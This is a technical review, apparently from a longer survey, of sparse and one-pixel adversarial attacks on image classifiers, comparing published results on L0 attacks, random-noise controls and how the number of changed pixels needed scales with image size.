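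Clipping a finished perturbation to fit a cap succeeds far less often than searching under the cap from the start. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, one attack succeeded 46.7% of the time when its perturbations were clipped, compared with 92.2% when it could redistribute its changes. Clipping reduced another attack's success rate to 3.8%. That attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so its images lie close to the decision boundary, and removing almost any part of the perturbation restores the correct label.

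Some attacks succeeded more often with a cap than without one, which would be impossible for an ideal attack because every capped perturbation is also available to the uncapped attacker. On an ImageNet transformer, success rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, because the uncapped search missed many perturbations that work. In a separate test on the ResNet-50, repeating the search five times narrowed a similar gap from 4 to 2 percentage points. A weak uncapped attack therefore inflates the share of success that remains under a cap.

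Adversarially trained networks gave mixed results. On two transformers trained against L∞ attacks, one attack kept 95% of its success only when there was no per-pixel cap. A second attack on the ImageNet transformer kept 95% of its success with a cap of 4/255, but this means little because it fooled only 6.0% of images even without the cap, compared with 20.8% for the first attack.

The linear account suggests why L∞ training might make attacks that concentrate their changes on a few pixels more effective. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in a linear classifier with two labels, an L∞ attack subtracts e times the sum of the absolute weights from the score favouring the correct label. Training against the attack favours a small sum, but a network can have a small sum and still keep a few large weights. They found that a network's weights became much more localised after such training. Nobody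 in these studies tested whether this explains the transformers' behaviour.

### Do L1 attacks produce the sparsest changes?

For a linear classifier, the best change to each colour value under an Lp limit is proportional to the slope of the classifier's score with respect to that value, raised to the power 1/(p − 1), as long as no colour value reaches the end of its range. If one colour value has twice the slope of another, it changes twice as much at p = 2, four times as much at p = 1.5, and about a thousand times as much at p = 1.1. Perturbations should therefore become sparser as p approaches 1.

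Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured this for p between 1 and 2, with nine network designs and four datasets. For every p, they set the limit so that the attack reduced accuracy to a third of its value on clean images. The attacks were therefore equally damaging and could be compared by shape. They used two measures of how unequally the total change is spread across the colour values, similar to measures of income inequality.

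Sparsity generally rose as p fell from 2, but it peaked near p = 1.3 rather than rising all the way to p = 1. On adversarially trained networks, this peak was the overall maximum. Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to a change of algorithm, because they used one attack at p = 1 and another from 1.01 upwards. The switch can explain a jump between those two values, but not a dip between 1.01 and 1.3. Such a dip might occur because an attack with p near 1 alters only a few colour values at each step, but different ones as the slopes change, so the finished perturbation covers many.

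The paper mostly describes the attack at p = 1 as the less sparse of the two algorithms, but one sentence describes it as the sparser one.

When Duhme and colleagues counted every pixel that changed at all, attacks with p near 1 altered almost the entire image on some adversarially trained transformers. They conclude that adversarial training works particularly well against sparse attacks. Their set-up can't establish that, because it never limits the number of pixels changed. Lowering a more robust network's accuracy to the same level takes a larger perturbation, and once the colour values with the largest gradients reach their minimum or maximum, an L1 attack has to change others. An attack limited to a fixed number of pixels might still have succeeded.

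### Does one pixel refute the adding-up of small changes?

Su and colleagues found that the one-pixel attack can fool a network on a considerable number of images. They argue that the accumulation of small changes over many dimensions might therefore not be needed to explain why networks are so sensitive.

A perturbation can be small in the number of pixels it changes or in how much it changes each one. Successful one-pixel perturbations are small only in the first sense, since they moved each colour value of the chosen pixel by about half its range. Goodfellow and colleagues set out to explain why changes of a few hundredths of the range or less can alter a label. On the standard CIFAR-10 network from the previous section, each changed pixel lowered the margin by 2.38 on average. If its effect shrinks in proportion to the size of the change, moving the same pixel by 8/255 would lower the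 margin by 0.07. That would change the label only if the image was already almost on the boundary, so the dense attack still needs the combined effect of many pixels.

A one-pixel attack can succeed on a linear classifier, so its success does not show that a network is nonlinear. In the earlier example with a margin of 1.5, suppose one pixel had slopes of 0.6 and all the others 0.02. Moving that pixel over its full range would lower the margin by up to 1.8 and change the label. Moving every colour value by 8/255 would also change it. Both attacks work on the same classifier, the first because one pixel has unusually large slopes and the second because there are so many pixels.

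Most sparse attacks also rely partly on accumulation. Changing one pixel usually failed on the original CIFAR-10 test images, so attackers had to change several. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that the effects of pixel swaps were nearly additive, which suggests that these combinations work largely by adding up a few large effects. Su and colleagues are right that some images need no accumulation over pixels when amplitude is unlimited, but their result does not change the explanation of dense attacks.

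Vargas and Su write, more defensibly, that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist the one-pixel attack, and vice versa. In the linear account, a dense L∞ attack depends on the sum of all slopes, while a one-pixel attack depends on the largest slope. A network can have a large sum without any steep slopes, or a small sum with a few steep ones. The L∞-trained networks in the earlier tables, which can be defeated by changing a few dozen pixels, are at least consistent with the second case.

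### How well do slopes predict a full pixel change?

The linear account would also explain sparse attacks if slopes predicted the effect of moving a pixel across its range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested this on 17 networks. For every unchanged pixel in the interrupted searches described in the previous section, the researchers predicted the effect of setting it to its most damaging extreme colour, then made the change.

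The correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on the ImageNet networks. The two networks trained against sparse attacks had correlations of −0.29 and −0.13, which is consistent with their misleading gradients.

The pixels with the largest predicted effects fell especially far short of those predictions. The table shows the average change in the margin for the top 0.1% of pixels by predicted effect. A negative change helps the attacker.

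| Network | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks (Gowal and colleagues) | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks (Sehwag and colleagues) | −0.564 | −0.110 |
| ImageNet ResNet-18, trained against L∞ attacks (Salman and colleagues) | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, trained against L∞ attacks (Wong and colleagues) | −0.079 | +0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the pixels had less than a fifth of the effect predicted from the slopes. On the two ImageNet networks, changing them helped the classifier on average. According to the paper, this happens because the pixels with the steepest slopes are also those whose slopes change most as the pixel values change.

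The slopes are more useful for choosing the direction of a change. A pixel has eight extreme colours, so a random guess finds the most damaging one 12.5% of the time. The signs of the three slopes gave the most damaging colour in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine densely trained CIFAR-10 networks and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet. On the networks trained against sparse attacks, the signs did no better than chance.

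Slopes also give better predictions for pixels that the attack has already changed. On the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the predicted and actual rankings of pixels' contributions had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 for changed pixels and 0.06 to 0.12 for unchanged ones.

These measurements probably understate how good the predictions are at the start of an attack. The researchers took them after the search had used many of the pixels that really were damaging, so the remaining pixels would include many whose slopes had been misleading all along. Consistent with this, on the nine densely trained CIFAR-10 networks, swaps guided by the gradient lowered the margin 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random swaps before step 100, but only 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000.

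The neat scaling that Godfrey and colleagues found can hold even if predictions for single pixels are poor. Their curves depend on the combined effect of many colour values, so errors on individual values can cancel out. Their attack also recalculated the slopes at each of its 16 steps, whereas the single-pixel test extrapolates across the whole change from the slope at one end.

Dense attacks also have the advantage that a prediction error large enough to cancel the effect of changing one pixel may be small compared with the effect of changing them all. The earlier limit on the prediction error for one pixel extends to whole images as Λ/2 times the squared L2 size of the perturbation, where Λ is an upper limit on how quickly the slopes change anywhere in the image. This comes to about 1.5 × Λ both for one pixel moved from black to white and for a whole CIFAR-10 image moved by 8/255. But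 with equal slopes, the predicted fall in the margin is 32 times as large for the dense attack, because the effects of its 1,024 small pixel changes add up.

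## How much of the damage comes from choosing the pixels?

In every attack described so far, the attacker chooses the pixels, their new colours or both. Comparing these attacks with random changes to the same number of pixels shows how much of the damage comes from that choice.

### One pixel at random

Su and colleagues ran this kind of control for their one-pixel attack on the Kaggle copy of CIFAR-10. For each image, they made 100 separate attempts, each changing one random pixel to a random colour, and counted a success if any attempt produced a wrong label. The last column of the table is calculated from the third.

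| Network | Evolutionary search | Best of 100 random changes | One random change, if all images were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.71% | 49.70% | 0.7% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 0.5% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 0.2% |

Su and colleagues conclude that vulnerable pixels are quite common, except on VGG16. But keeping the best of 100 random changes is itself a search, so the third column overstates how often a single random change succeeds. If one random change succeeds with probability p, at least one of 100 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 49.7% when p is about 0.7%. Images differ in vulnerability, so the true average of p is somewhat higher than the value in the last column.

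The paper also gives 80,000 evaluations for both methods, which doesn't fit 100 tries per image. With 80,000 random changes, each of the 1,024 pixels would get about 78 different colours, and random trial would be unlikely to trail the search by 48 points on VGG16. 100 tries is therefore more plausible.

The earlier test by Vargas and Su gives a more direct estimate. When they moved a successful colour change to a random position in the same image, it still worked in 3.1% of cases on the ResNet and 4.9% on LeNet. If random changes almost never work on images that resisted the search, one random change fools the ResNet on about 1% of all correctly labelled images and LeNet on about 3%, compared with 33% and 59% for the search. The random changes also had the advantage of a colour that had already worked elsewhere in the image.

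In the blog post *MNIST pixel attacks with Pytorch*, Trencseni (2019) tested a network that labelled 98.9% of clean handwritten digits correctly. He turned each of the 784 pixels white in turn and found that a single white pixel could cause a wrong label in only 69 of 10,000 test images. He tested no other colours, so the number of vulnerable digits may be higher.

### Many pixels at random

Trencseni also changed as many as 19 random pixels to white, about 2.4% of the image. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line, though he had expected it to hold up at first and then collapse. When he set the pixels to 5, five times the valid maximum, accuracy was down to about 50% at 20 pixels. The size of each change therefore matters a great deal even when the positions are random.

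*HOLE* (2025), a paper on visualising a network's internal representations, tests classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with larger amounts of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise, which set each pixel to an extreme value with a probability of 10% (about 102 pixels per image), cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 89.5% to 10.0% and a vision transformer's from 96.0% to 62.0%. Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount from a bell curve to every colour value, did less harm. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the transformer's accuracy stayed above 89%, while the ResNet-50's fell below 63%.

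With ten equally common classes, a network that gives every image the same label scores 10.0%. The ResNet-50 had exactly this accuracy under a second type of noise as well, so it had probably stopped responding to what the images showed. Ten well-chosen pixels reduced the accuracy of the standard CIFAR-10 network described earlier to 0.1%. Random noise took about ten times as many pixels to reduce the ResNet-50 to chance accuracy, and the transformer still classified most images correctly. The factor of ten is only a rough guide because the networks differ.

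*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tested classifiers built on CLIP and DINOv2, two large networks trained on broad collections of images. Gaussian noise reduced accuracy by 5.4 and 4.4 points in two of the comparisons. A blur resembling frosted glass reduced accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%.

Older networks were more fragile. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an Inception v3 network on ImageNet photographs at five levels of noise. Its accuracy averaged 40.3% under Gaussian noise and 38.0% under impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise. Training on noisy images raised these figures to 67.5% and 66.4%.

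The noise-trained network was still sensitive to the file format. It labelled 57% of the images correctly at the most severe level of Gaussian noise, but only 10% when the same images had been saved as compressed JPEG files. People can barely see the difference between the two versions.

### Why random directions do so little

The linear example from the previous section had a margin of 1.5 and 3,072 slopes of size 0.02. Moving every colour value by 8/255 in the harmful direction lowered the margin by 1.93. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, most of the increases and decreases cancel out. The total effect then has a standard deviation of

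0.02 × 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 0.035,

so the boundary is 43 standard deviations away, and noise of this size will practically never reach it. Choosing the directions makes the attack √n times as strong, where n is the number of colour values. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet crop. The semi-random noise theorem gives the same square root when the attacker has only one random direction.

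Random sparse changes also cancel out. In the same example, changing 25 pixels to well-chosen colours brings the margin to zero, but with random colours the standard deviation of the change in margin is at most about 0.17. The whole advantage comes from choosing the colours, because all the slopes in this example are equal. On real networks the positions matter too, since the colours in Vargas and Su's test usually stopped working when moved to other pixels.

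The example fails for heavy noise. It predicts that salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of the pixels would shift the margin by at most 0.35 in a typical case, which is far too little to change the label. But that amount of noise made the ResNet-50 useless. The example's slopes are invented, which may explain part of the mismatch, but a network would not give nearly every noisy image the same label if the random effects cancelled. Large random changes probably push such a network into a range where its original slopes no longer apply.

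### Stable under noise, but easy to attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random and adversarial changes of known L2 size. For each correctly labelled image, they computed the gradient once and moved the image along it in small steps until the label changed. They then tried 2,000 random changes to the whole image, up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large as the adversarial change.

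The random columns give the share of attackable images on which at least one of the 2,000 changes worked. For the first three datasets, the networks only had to tell two classes apart, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Test images | Adversarial attack | Random, up to 2 times as large | Random, up to 5 times | Random, up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
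| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Even the last column overstates the effect of random changes, because each image had 2,000 chances to be misclassified. On ImageNet, at least 97% of the attackable images kept their label through all 2,000 changes.

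Sutton and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a flat decision boundary. If a random change may be up to m times as long as the distance to the boundary, the probability that it crosses is at most

½ × (1 − 1/m²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and m = 10, this probability is about one in ten million. It shrinks exponentially as n grows, so a developer who looks for weaknesses by adding random noise may need impossibly many samples.

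However, the measured rates are much higher than the theorem allows. With 2,000 tries at one in ten million each, only about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images should have changed label, but 40.6% did. The most likely reason is that the attack followed a single direction and so overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance on these images was about 60% of the measured one, a flat boundary would explain the observed rate. A curved boundary could also contribute.

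The theorem also needs a gap between the images and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues show that if two classes meet with no gap, the share of random changes that alter the label doesn't shrink to zero as the number of dimensions grows.

### What errors in noise reveal about the boundary

Ford and colleagues use nearly the same geometry to argue that a classifier's errors on randomly noisy images do reveal adversarial examples. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise perpendicular to it affects the label, and for Gaussian noise this part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the image, because the top 1% of the bell curve begins there.

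With σ = 0.1, that puts the boundary 0.23 from the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical L2 size of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54, about 24 times that distance. In three dimensions, the noise would have a typical size of 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary.

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for most images. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 were labeled "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose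 errors were farther away than predicted.

The search could miss closer errors, so this agreement concerns only the nearest errors it found. Ford and colleagues also show, without assuming a flat boundary, that for any network that misclassifies 1% of noisy images with σ = 0.1, at least half of all these noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. This applies to the noisy images but not to the clean image they came from.

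The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they use noise of different sizes. Ford and colleagues' formula implies that a 1% error rate on CIFAR-10 requires noise about 24 times as large as the smallest adversarial change, but Sutton and colleagues tested noise only up to ten times as large. Random noise can therefore provide information about the boundary, but only if it is large enough to cause errors that an experimenter can count.

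They disagree more directly about training on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to attacks, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement and a large loss of accuracy. Differences in the training noise may explain part of the disagreement. Ford and colleagues drew a new noise level for every image from a range starting at zero, so their networks also saw nearly clean images. Sutton and colleagues drew their noise from a ball. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all points in a ball lie close to its surface, so their noise was almost constant in size.

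### Choosing pixels to keep the label

Researchers often use deletion and insertion curves to study which parts of an image a network relies on. For a deletion curve, they blank out pixels from most to least important and record the network's confidence after each step. For an insertion curve, they start from a blank or blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order. If the ranking is good, confidence drops early on the deletion curve and rises early on the insertion curve.

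Lowering the classifier's confidence would usually take more pixels by deletion than by attack, because blanking a pixel mostly removes information instead of adding evidence for another label.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, removed the least important pixels first. At each step they tried replacing each remaining pixel in turn with the average colour of the dataset, and kept the replacement that reduced confidence least. Going through all the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image this way takes about 525,000 evaluations of the network. For ImageNet they ranked the pixels by gradient and masked many at a time.

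For CIFAR-10 images that the networks had labelled with at least 99% confidence, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough on average to maintain that level of confidence. That is about 50 of the 1,024 pixels, and they look like meaningless dots to a person. When Carter and colleagues kept only a selected 5% of the pixels in every test image, three networks labelled these reduced images as accurately as the full ones, and their average confidence rose by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points. Random subsets of the same size worked significantly worse.

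A network that loses most of its accuracy when three pixels change can still give the same answer when 970 pixels go blank. The search for those 970 pixels favours the predicted label, so the result shows how well confidence can hold up when the pixels are chosen to preserve it.

The chosen pixels are also specific to the network. One ResNet-18 reached 94.8% accuracy on the 5% subsets of pixels chosen using its own predictions, but a second ResNet-18 reached only 25.8% on the same subsets. Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on such subsets alone, with little loss of test accuracy, and conclude that the pixels carry real statistical patterns from the dataset. But some of that accuracy may come from the pixels' positions, which could encode the first network's predictions because those predictions guided the choice.

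In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025), Nie, Zhang and colleagues changed the whole image while keeping the label. They reversed the usual gradient attack so that each step made the correct label more likely, and continued until the picture was unrecognisable. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, with a stated perturbation size of 80/255 per colour value.

Each network still gave the original label to between 43.5% and 94.4% of the images made with it, depending on the network and the version of the method. Average confidence was between 66.9% and 95.8%. A standard measure of structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was below 0.01.

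Nie and colleagues fitted the changes to the first network only, so the other three serve as a control. Those three gave the original label to at most 3.8% of the images, and often to none. Changes this large normally make a network give a different label, and the first network kept the original only because the changes were fitted to it.

The exact size of the changes is uncertain. The paper reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 to 7.3 decibels, which means a root-mean-square change of 0.43 to 0.50 if colours run from 0 to 1. That exceeds the stated 80/255, or 0.31, so the two figures may use different colour scales.

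## Do larger images need more changed pixels?

The standard CIFAR-10 network fails on almost every image once an attacker can change ten pixels, while the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 reaches that point at about 100 pixels. This is about ten times as many pixels but a smaller share of the image, 0.2% instead of 1%.

An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, on which changing ten pixels is enough. If the number needed did not depend on image size, ten would also be enough on ImageNet. If it grew in proportion to the total number of pixels, the attacker would need to change 490, and if it grew with the square root of that total, 70. Of these three predictions, 70 is the closest to the number the attacks needed.

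We can't answer the question from this pair of networks, because they also differ in design, training images and number of labels (10 and 1,000). More similar pairs give quite different answers. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes an L∞-trained ResNet-18 for each dataset. The CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 7.6% at 20 changed pixels. The ImageNet network has 11.4% at 20 pixels and 4.2% at 50, so it would reach 7.6% at roughly 32 pixels, only 1.6 times as many. For two L∞-trained XCiT transformers, the ratio is above five, since the CIFAR-10 network has 8.9% at 20 pixels and the ImageNet network has 14.7% even at 100. Even these pairs differ in labels and training images. ImageNet networks also tend to mislabel more images before any attack, which lowers their robust accuracy however many pixels are changed.

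### As many changes as labels

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the number of changes an attacker needs hardly depends on the size of the image. If a network has m labels, they expect an attacker to reach any of them by changing about m coordinates. A coordinate is one input number, which is a pixel in a grey image or one colour value of a pixel in a colour image.

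Take a network with two labels whose logits depend linearly on the input. An image has a logit of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the attacker wants 1 and 4, the logits of some picture of a dog. The cat logit must fall by 4 and the dog logit must rise by 3. Suppose that raising one coordinate by a full unit adds 1 to the cat logit and 2 to the dog logit, and that raising another adds 3 and 1. The two changes a and b must then satisfy

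a + 3b = −4 and 2a + b = 3,

which gives a = 2.6 and b = −2.2. Two equations with two unknowns almost always have a solution, whether the image has ten other coordinates or a million. With m labels there are m equations, so m coordinates are enough.

Deep networks are not linear, but many of them are piecewise linear. Their units are ReLUs, which replace negative numbers by zero and pass positive ones on unchanged. The input space then splits into regions, and within each region the logits are linear. The attack works as follows:

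1. Draw a straight line from the image to any picture with the target label, and record how the logits change along it.
2. Choose m coordinates and freeze all the others.
3. Solve the m equations that make the logits follow the recorded path.
4. At the edge of the region, solve the new region's equations, and continue until the logits equal those of the target picture.

The attack may cross many regions, but it always changes the same m coordinates, so the number of changed coordinates does not grow with the number of regions crossed. This is specific to L0, since under L2 many small steps can add up to a large change.

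After the attack crosses an edge, following the equations on the other side sometimes leads straight back across it. Changing one extra coordinate leaves some choice of direction and avoids this, so the prediction is m + 1 rather than m. The attack might also take ever smaller steps and never reach its target, and Shamir and colleagues have not proved that it won't.

They tested the prediction on handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels and ten labels, with a small network that was right on 95.72% of test images. They let the attack change only the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images. The attack turned a "7" into each of the other nine digits and reproduced all ten logits of the target picture, using 1,000 randomised attempts, many of which failed. They found no solution with ten pixels.

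Reproducing ten logits is much harder than changing the label, so 11 is not the minimum number of pixels that must be changed to alter that image's label. A test at a single image size also can't show that size is irrelevant.

In a simpler setting, larger inputs even need fewer changes. Shamir and colleagues divided the space into about a million cells with 20 flat boundaries and asked how many coordinates must change to get from one cell to another. Changing a coordinate moves the point towards some boundaries and away from others, in one of 2²⁰ patterns. If the input has more than about a million coordinates, at least one probably has the right pattern, so changing that one is enough. If the attacker can change two, an input with a few hundred coordinates is usually large enough.

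### When values must stay in range

All this assumes that a coordinate can take any value. In the example, the changes of 2.6 and −2.2 are each more than twice the full colour range. An attacker who must stay within that range has to change more coordinates, and Shamir and colleagues do not determine how many more.

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the difference is large. With ten labels, the prediction is that changing 11 colour values is enough, and five pixels contain 15. Yet at five pixels the attacks discussed earlier failed on roughly half of the images, on both the L∞-trained and the L2-trained network. If 11 values are enough within the colour range, the attacks missed a successful change on each of those images. Shamir and colleagues also expect adversarial training not to affect whether such examples exist, but at five pixels the best attacks find far fewer of them on adversarially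 trained networks.

On ImageNet, the argument implies that changing about 1,000 colour values, or at least 334 pixels, should be enough to reach any chosen label. The standard ResNet-50 misclassifies nearly every image when only 100 pixels are changed. This is consistent with the argument, but it means that the number of labels is a poor guide to how many pixels an untargeted attack needs.

### How the evidence is spread

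Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under L0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, ask how many changes the best possible classifier could withstand. They use artificial inputs. In the simplest example, each input is a list of d independent random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 1/√d for one label and −1/√d for the other. Each number is weak evidence of the label, and the total evidence doesn't depend on d. Without an attacker, the best classifier uses the sign of the numbers' sum and is wrong about 16% of the time.

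An attacker can overturn that sum by making a single number large enough. A truncated sum prevents this by leaving out the k largest and k smallest numbers. If the numbers are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and k = 2, only the 0.5 remains. An attacker who changes the 0.2 to a million raises the result only to 0.6.

Delgosha and colleagues prove that the truncated sum does almost as well as if there were no attacker when the number of changes is well below √(d/log d). With more than √d × log d changes, no classifier does better than guessing when d is large. The number of changes an attacker needs is therefore about √d, up to logarithmic factors.

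The square root comes from the attacker's side of the proof. The two bell curves for each number overlap almost completely, so the attacker rarely needs to change it. When a number is more likely under the true label, the attacker sometimes replaces it with a random value between −1 and 1, just often enough to make the result equally likely under both labels. Each number changes with a probability of about 0.8/√d, so about 0.8√d numbers change in total, which is 44 for d = 3,072 and 310 for d = 150,528. Unlike the attack of Shamir and colleagues, this attack needs no extreme values.

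The threshold's square-root growth depends on the evidence being spread evenly. If a few numbers hold nearly all of the evidence, the attacker only has to erase those, however many there are in total. When the clean error rate stays fixed, the threshold's growth can range from none to √d, and in some cases errors rise gradually without a threshold.

How evidence is spread also affects which evidence a classifier should use. In another example, one number is centred on d^(−1/3) and so carries much more evidence than any other. A classifier that ignores this number can withstand nearly √d changes, compared with only about d^(1/3) for one that uses it.

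These results seem to conflict with the claim, which Delgosha and colleagues attribute to Shamir and colleagues, that every piecewise-linear classifier fails completely against sparse attacks. The truncated sum is itself piecewise linear, because sorting takes only maxima and minima, which ReLUs can compute exactly. It resists these attacks because a number stops affecting the sum once it becomes extreme, so the attacker's equations no longer have a solution. Shamir and colleagues dismiss that case as having probability zero, which is reasonable for random weights but not for a network built to ignore outliers. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) likewise says that truncation and adversarial training together make provable robustness possible in this kind of model.

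### A square root for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a limit that applies to any classifier, however it works. With n colour values between 0 and 1, the possible images fill an n-dimensional cube. Take a label that the classifier gives to at most half of the cube, and draw a random image that really belongs to that class. With probability at least

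1 − 2U × exp(−k²/n),

the classifier either mislabels the image already or will do so after a change to at most k values, all within the valid range. U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, where 1 is the density of pure random noise.

Random black-and-white images show where the square root comes from. Suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" if more than half of its pixels are white. If each pixel is equally likely to be black or white, the number of white pixels has a standard deviation of √n/2. With 10,000 pixels, about 95% of images have between 4,900 and 5,100 white ones, so changing their labels takes at most about 100 flips. With a million pixels, it takes at most about 1,000. That is ten times as many flips, but the share of pixels changed falls from 1% to 0.1%. No other rule that splits the set of possible images in half can be much more robust, because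 an isoperimetric inequality limits how far most images can be from a set that contains half of them.

With U = 1, the formula guarantees success on 99% of the images when the attacker can change 128 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, or 893 of the 150,528 in an ImageNet crop. But photographs are nothing like random noise. If every colour value of a class independently covered only half of its range, U would be 2ⁿ, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until the attacker could change 83% of the values. That threshold grows in proportion to the number of colour values rather than to its square root. If each value covered less than about 37% of its range, the theorem would guarantee nothing however many values the attacker could change.

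Real classes seem to be concentrated in this way. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues scaled high-resolution images down to several sizes and estimated how much of the cube each class fills (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, 2026). The volume shrank exponentially as the resolution rose. This invalidates the assumption behind the theorem, though it doesn't prove that robust classifiers exist.

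### Changing only the resolution

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels, which adds no new information. They prove that the best achievable robustness stays the same if the attacker's L2 limit grows by a factor of b, and say a similar result is possible for pixel counts. Because each original pixel becomes b² pixels, the number an attacker must change then grows roughly in proportion to the total number of pixels. A classifier could get most of this protection by taking the median of each block, since an attacker would have to change at least five pixels in a block of nine to alter the median.

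Standard training doesn't find that solution. In the experiments with L2 attacks, networks trained this way became much easier to fool as the digits grew. With adversarial training, the L2 distance needed to fool the network doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data matter more than the number of dimensions. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but the CIFAR-10 network was far more vulnerable.

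In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) attribute the vulnerability to the networks instead. Training starts from random weights, which developers make smaller when a unit has more inputs so that signals keep the same strength. In an untrained network with d input values, the slope of the output with respect to each input value therefore has a typical size of 1/√d. An L∞ attack can change every input value, so its effect is proportional to the sum of the sizes of all d slopes, which grows as √d.

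To test whether this still holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 by 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with equal numbers of weights at each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the sum of the slopes still grew with √d and the networks became more vulnerable to dense attacks. Sufficiently strong adversarial training removed the dependence but reduced accuracy somewhat. They found the same dependence when they instead shrank real 256 by 256 photographs. Adversarial training gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-sized photographs than on the reduced ones.

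For sparse attacks, the same slopes imply the opposite, that larger images are harder to attack. Moving k pixels across their full range lowers the margin by an amount proportional to k/√d, so k has to grow as √d. An image seven times as wide would need seven times as many changed pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not test this, and slopes poorly predict the effect of such large pixel changes. They describe larger images as more vulnerable under every Lp norm because they let the permitted perturbation grow with the image. Under a fixed L1 limit, their formula implies that larger images are harder to attack.

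Results from other experiments are also mixed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that higher-resolution images needed less distortion for a given success rate, on both standard and more robust networks. In their theory, distortion is the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 size of the change divided by the number of values. If their experiments use the same measure, the total change could still increase with resolution even though the distortion per value fell.

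In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) used a single ResNet-50 and varied only the resolution of the perturbation, scaling it up with the image before classification. He looked for one perturbation that would make the model give each of many images its own chosen wrong label. At higher resolutions, the perturbation worked on more images, with a smaller L∞ size and about the same L2 size. This is partly expected, because a fine grid can roughly reproduce any pattern from a coarse one. A limit on the number of changed pixels would shrink that advantage, because reproducing one coarse pixel means changing many fine ones.

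In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), networks trained on 224 by 224 images were most robust to L∞ attacks when the test images were larger, at 256 or 288 pixels wide. Under L2 attacks, larger test images brought a marginal gain if the limit on the perturbation's size grew in proportion to the image width.

None of these experiments limited the number of changed pixels, so they bear on the question only through the slopes and the theory.

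### Where the predictions conflict

The table shows how the number of changed pixels should grow from a CIFAR-10 image to an ImageNet crop if only the image size differed.

| Account | Growth in the number | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir and colleagues, values without limits | None | 1 |
| Delgosha and colleagues, evidence in a few values | None | 1 |
| Delgosha and colleagues, evidence spread evenly | Square root | 7 |
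| Shafahi and colleagues, images spread like noise | At most the square root | up to 7 |
| Slopes measured by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Square root | 7 |
| Enlarged copies, best possible classifier | In proportion to size | about 49 |

These accounts conflict partly because the last row is about the best possible classifier for images that contain no extra detail, while the slopes are about the classifiers that ordinary training produces.

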